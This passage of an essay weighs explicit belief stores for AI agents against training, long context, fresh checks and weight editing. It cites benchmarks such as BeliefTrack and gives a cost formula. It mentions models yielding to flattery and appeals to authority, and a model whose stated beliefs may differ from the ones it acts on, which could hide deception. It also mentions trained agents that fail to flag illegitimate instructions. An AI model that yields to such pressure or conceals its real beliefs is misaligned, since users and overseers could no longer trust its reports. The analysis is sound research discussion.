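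Cyc looks like an argument against building one. It took about 2,000 person-years to write, and adding more people generally lowered the team's total output. Its general-purpose theorem prover was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. The team quietly turned it off about ten years before Lenat and Marcus's 2023 paper and relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners instead. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad enough and that language models converse far better. But comparing Cyc with language models isn't a clean test of explicit knowledge. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on AI research possibly because it was a closed system.

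A belief store for the licence example also contains a different kind of knowledge from Cyc. People entered facts into Cyc by hand, such as that animals have heads, which a language model now learns from text. The belief store records that D's owner withdrew permission on 1 March, which a model could not have learned from earlier training. The model can write this entry itself.

Sutton's lesson does apply to the parts of these systems that people still write, such as CUPMem's list of topics or the rules a solver needs. I expect better models to make those parts obsolete first. The lesson is also a reason to avoid elaborate structure for its own sake. *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on graph memories as inconsistent and compares graphs with simpler forms one stage at a time. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour graphs, accept that the benefits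 depend on how a system builds, updates and searches the graph.

### "Consistency is not truth"

A set of false beliefs can be consistent, and REFLEX sometimes removed a contradiction by changing a right answer to a wrong one. An unalterable record doesn't solve this problem. Wright (2025), in *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents*, claims that agents whose every output must follow from entries in such a record "cannot hallucinate". But if someone sent the assistant a forged notice about D, the record would prove only when the assistant stored the notice and that nobody had changed it since. The assistant could still derive a false conclusion from it.

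Defenders of explicit beliefs should accept this objection. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, and people can use the recorded sources to work out where to look. The Cyc project used contradictions this way. When a new statement contradicted an old one, a tool alerted the person entering it, who often found that both were true, but in different years or circumstances. Bengio and colleagues are similarly careful with the word "honest". An honest Predictor reports what its evidence supports, so it will be wrong if that evidence is poor.

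### "The store is not what the model believes"

The model may record one belief in the store and act on another. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu et al.) reports a mismatch of this kind in puzzles where a model lists the answers that are still possible. The model sometimes left a correct candidate off its list but ranked it first when asked to rank all the candidates.

How much it matters whether the store matches the model's own beliefs depends on what the store is for. If a program blocks a launch whenever the store lacks a valid permission, what the model believes about the licence is irrelevant, just as a company's contracts bind it whatever its staff think of them. But if the store is meant to show whether a model is deceiving its users, entries written by that model are poor evidence.

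Bengio and colleagues try to narrow the gap between a model's stated reasons and the actual basis for its predictions by having the Explainer's statements contribute to the prediction. Training also penalises statements whose probabilities don't fit together. They acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs it never expresses in language. The same doubt applies to any reasons a model gives for its answers.

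### "A long context or a fresh check is enough"

If the model can read the whole history at once, a belief store may add little. PACMI's propagation made only a small difference when the new evidence was nearly always in the model's context, and Nous's method of updating made no measurable difference on LoCoMo. Wang and colleagues' argument for Tether, that a model can't use a record outside its context window, still holds, but it covers fewer cases as windows grow. Even when the history fits, reading all of it for each request uses tokens, and models often miss information in their context.

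Checking claims afresh is a stronger alternative to a belief store. In FALLOUT, an agent that verified everything published no objects with a failure upstream, so a store could not have improved on that result. Where checks are quick and reliable, a store can at most save money. The case for a store is stronger where checks are slow, for example when one requires a week's wait for a lawyer. A fresh check also can't establish what the assistant believed last month, or why.

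### Training the model to track evidence: BeliefTrack

Training is a more serious alternative than any of these. BeliefTrack, the benchmark Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, has two closed worlds, each with a fixed list of candidate answers. One is the puzzle about hidden number rules. In the other, the candidates are faults in an electrical circuit, such as a dead battery, and the evidence is instrument readings. At each turn, the model lists every candidate that the evidence still allows, and a program computes the correct list.

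The benchmark measures three kinds of failure:

- **Failed Stay:** new evidence leaves the correct list unchanged, but the model doesn't keep to it.
- **Failed Update:** someone corrects an earlier piece of evidence, but the model doesn't move to the new correct list.
- **Failed Isolation:** the model is right without irrelevant remarks and wrong with them.

The irrelevant remarks praise the model's current answer, appeal to authority, or use deadlines or emotion to apply pressure. Appeals to authority were the most harmful.

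Xu and colleagues compared two remedies. The first was a prompt that told the model to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore everything else and reconsider all the candidates after a correction. The second was reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer equal to

(candidates on both lists) / (candidates on either list).

If the correct list is {A, B} and the model answers {A, B, C}, the reward is 2/3. The training data contained no irrelevant remarks, and the rules and faults used in training didn't appear in the test.

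The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model failed, in the order stay / update / isolation.

| Model and method | Number rules | Circuit faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 / 98 / 97 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| with the prompt | 79 / 80 / 95 | 48 / 88 / 92 |
| trained on rules | 0 / 2 / 20 | 6 / 28 / 35 |
| trained on circuits | 42 / 74 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47 / 60 / 84 | 43 / 63 / 95 |
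| with the prompt | 49 / 69 / 81 | 47 / 63 / 81 |
| trained on rules | 6 / 8 / 19 | 20 / 21 / 35 |
| trained on circuits | 31 / 34 / 42 | 12 / 16 / 16 |

The prompt helped the older model somewhat but made the newer one slightly or clearly worse on four of the six measures. Training reduced the failure rates by an average of 70.9% across all 24 comparisons, half of which tested a model on the world it hadn't trained on. The average reduction was 86.5% in the training world and 55.2% in the other, so some of what the models learned carried over. Their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

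Untrained models also failed more often when the important evidence was further back in the conversation. This affected trained models much less, which is encouraging for long tasks. Xu and colleagues then calculated the average difference between the internal signals of the trained and untrained models and added it to the untrained model's signals. This alone cut failures by 46.1%, which suggests that training partly works by making a fairly general change in how the model handles evidence.

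The failure rates are higher than a user would experience, because a case counts as failed if any of three runs fails. If the runs were independent, a 26% chance of failure in each would produce a failure rate of about 60%.

There are better reasons to doubt that the result carries over to the licence example. Xu and colleagues trained only two small models. GPT-5.2 also made errors in their pilot test, but they didn't train a model that large, and stronger models have appeared since. The reward also requires a program that can work out the correct list at every turn. In these puzzles, that program could keep the list in the model's place. BeliefTrack compares training with prompting but doesn't test either against an external store. Nobody can list every possibility in a company's affairs in advance, so both the reward and an exact solver would be much harder to build there.

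The puzzles also mark clearly what counts as evidence. A model that learns from them to ignore appeals to authority might ignore a notice from D's owner, even though the owner's authority over the licence is what makes the notice relevant. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters too much may stop responding to legitimate feedback.

Finally, the trained model leaves no record to inspect. A company could avoid choosing between training and a store by training a model to write to a store and use it. MemReader's developers trained a model for the writing part.

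### Training an agent to withdraw its plans

In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) tested training on a task closer to the licence example. A simulated agent has prepared actions such as purchase orders, and then someone corrects a supplier's certificate or revokes a budget. The agent should suspend the actions that have lost their support, keep the others, and resume a suspended action once the problem is fixed.

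Abouzahra trained four versions of Qwen2.5-3B on correct decisions in 3,000 scenarios and compared them with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters without this training.

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that match the correct policy | 45–63% | 77–92% |
| Required withdrawals made | At most 6% | 46–86% |

One version, trained on scenarios without backup sources of support, made serious mistakes that these averages don't show. It wrongly withdrew an action in 26 of the 34 tests where the action had lost one source of support but still had another. That agent would cancel the sale of M even though the separate agreement still allowed it. The three versions trained with backup sources made at most one such mistake each.

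But all four trained versions were worse than the larger untrained models at handling actions that are forbidden in combination, which none of the training data covered. They also failed to report illegitimate instructions when they should have. One of the better versions still proposed at least one unsafe action in 30% to 53% of episodes, depending on the test.

Abouzahra trained each version only once, and the trained and untrained models ran at different numerical precision, so some of the differences may have other causes. The 26 mistakes are still a useful warning, because Doyle's rule that one working justification is enough to support a belief would have avoided all of them. The simulation gives the agent its dependencies. When a system has these, a program can apply the rule exactly, so there is little reason to train a model to learn it from examples.

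### Editing beliefs in the weights

Developers can also change a model's answer about a single fact with editing methods, which adjust some of its weights and take far less computation than retraining.

The difficulty is again with consequences. An edit about D's licence should also change the model's answers about selling M and launching the app, but the weights contain no list of what depends on the licence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that the editing methods of the time failed to change related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. An edit can also disturb unrelated answers, so developers have to test for that too, as the study of WISE, a 2024 editing method, did.

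Even a perfect edit wouldn't record who withdrew the permission or when. Many companies also use a model they can't edit, which serves other customers who have their own agreements with D's owner. Editing is better suited to correcting a stable public fact that the model has learned wrongly.

### A guide by task

Whether to build such a system depends mainly on how often the facts change, how much depends on each fact, how much time or money it takes to recheck one, and whether anyone will need to audit the decisions.

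Lin and colleagues' example shows why dependencies matter. Suppose the agent has stored both A and B, and a notice then cancels B. Leaving the plan alone has an expected loss of 1/4. Discarding both facts reduces the loss to 1/8, because half the time the agent repeats work it has already finished. Changing only B and the joint release reduces it to zero. If there were no dependencies to follow, a dated list of facts would work equally well.

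The cost of checks is easier to put into a formula. Compared with checking everything afresh, a store pays for itself over n decisions if

n × s × c > B + n × (u + q × L),

where s is the number of checks it saves per decision, c the cost of a check, B the cost of building the store and u its upkeep per decision. The last term is the added risk, with q the extra probability of a bad action and L the loss it would cause.

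Tether saved about 1.5 checks per request in FALLOUT. The other numbers here are invented. If a check costs $10, skipping that many saves $15,000 over 1,000 decisions. Suppose the store costs $5,000 to build and $0.50 per decision to maintain, and causes one extra bad action in those 1,000 decisions. If the bad action costs $5,000, the store costs $10,500 in total and is worth building. If the bad action costs $50,000, the total is $55,500 and the company is better off checking everything. It could also use the store for routine decisions and run fresh checks only when a mistake would be expensive.

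Reuse also matters. If a store serves ten decisions, each must return an average of $500 to recover the $5,000. In tests on 3,075 questions, Lin and colleagues found that repeated use helped to offset what was spent on building a memory, and that the best kind of memory varied with the task.

| Task | What changes, and what depends on it | Checks and audit | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a fixed set of documents | Little changes | Cheap checks, no audit | A plain model with the documents in view |
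| Remembering a user's preferences | Some change, with few dependencies | The user can confirm them | Dated facts, with the original messages |
| Publishing software that a quick scan can verify | Frequent changes, many dependencies | Cheap, reliable checks | Verify everything before publishing |
| Selling products under licences and legal reviews | Occasional changes, many dependencies | Slow checks, audit likely | A store with justifications, and a program that blocks unsafe actions |
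| Finding a fault from a known list | Every reading matters | A program can compute the answer | Let the program keep the list, or train the model if it must work alone |
| Following a scientific or legal dispute | Opinions differ for a long time | No check can settle it yet | Record each claim with its source, and leave the conflict open |

The need for an audit can justify keeping records even when, according to the formula, a store would lose money. If D's owner complains about the sale of 5 March, for example, the dated notice and a log of the assistant's decisions may be enough to show what the company knew that day, without a solver or automatic revision.
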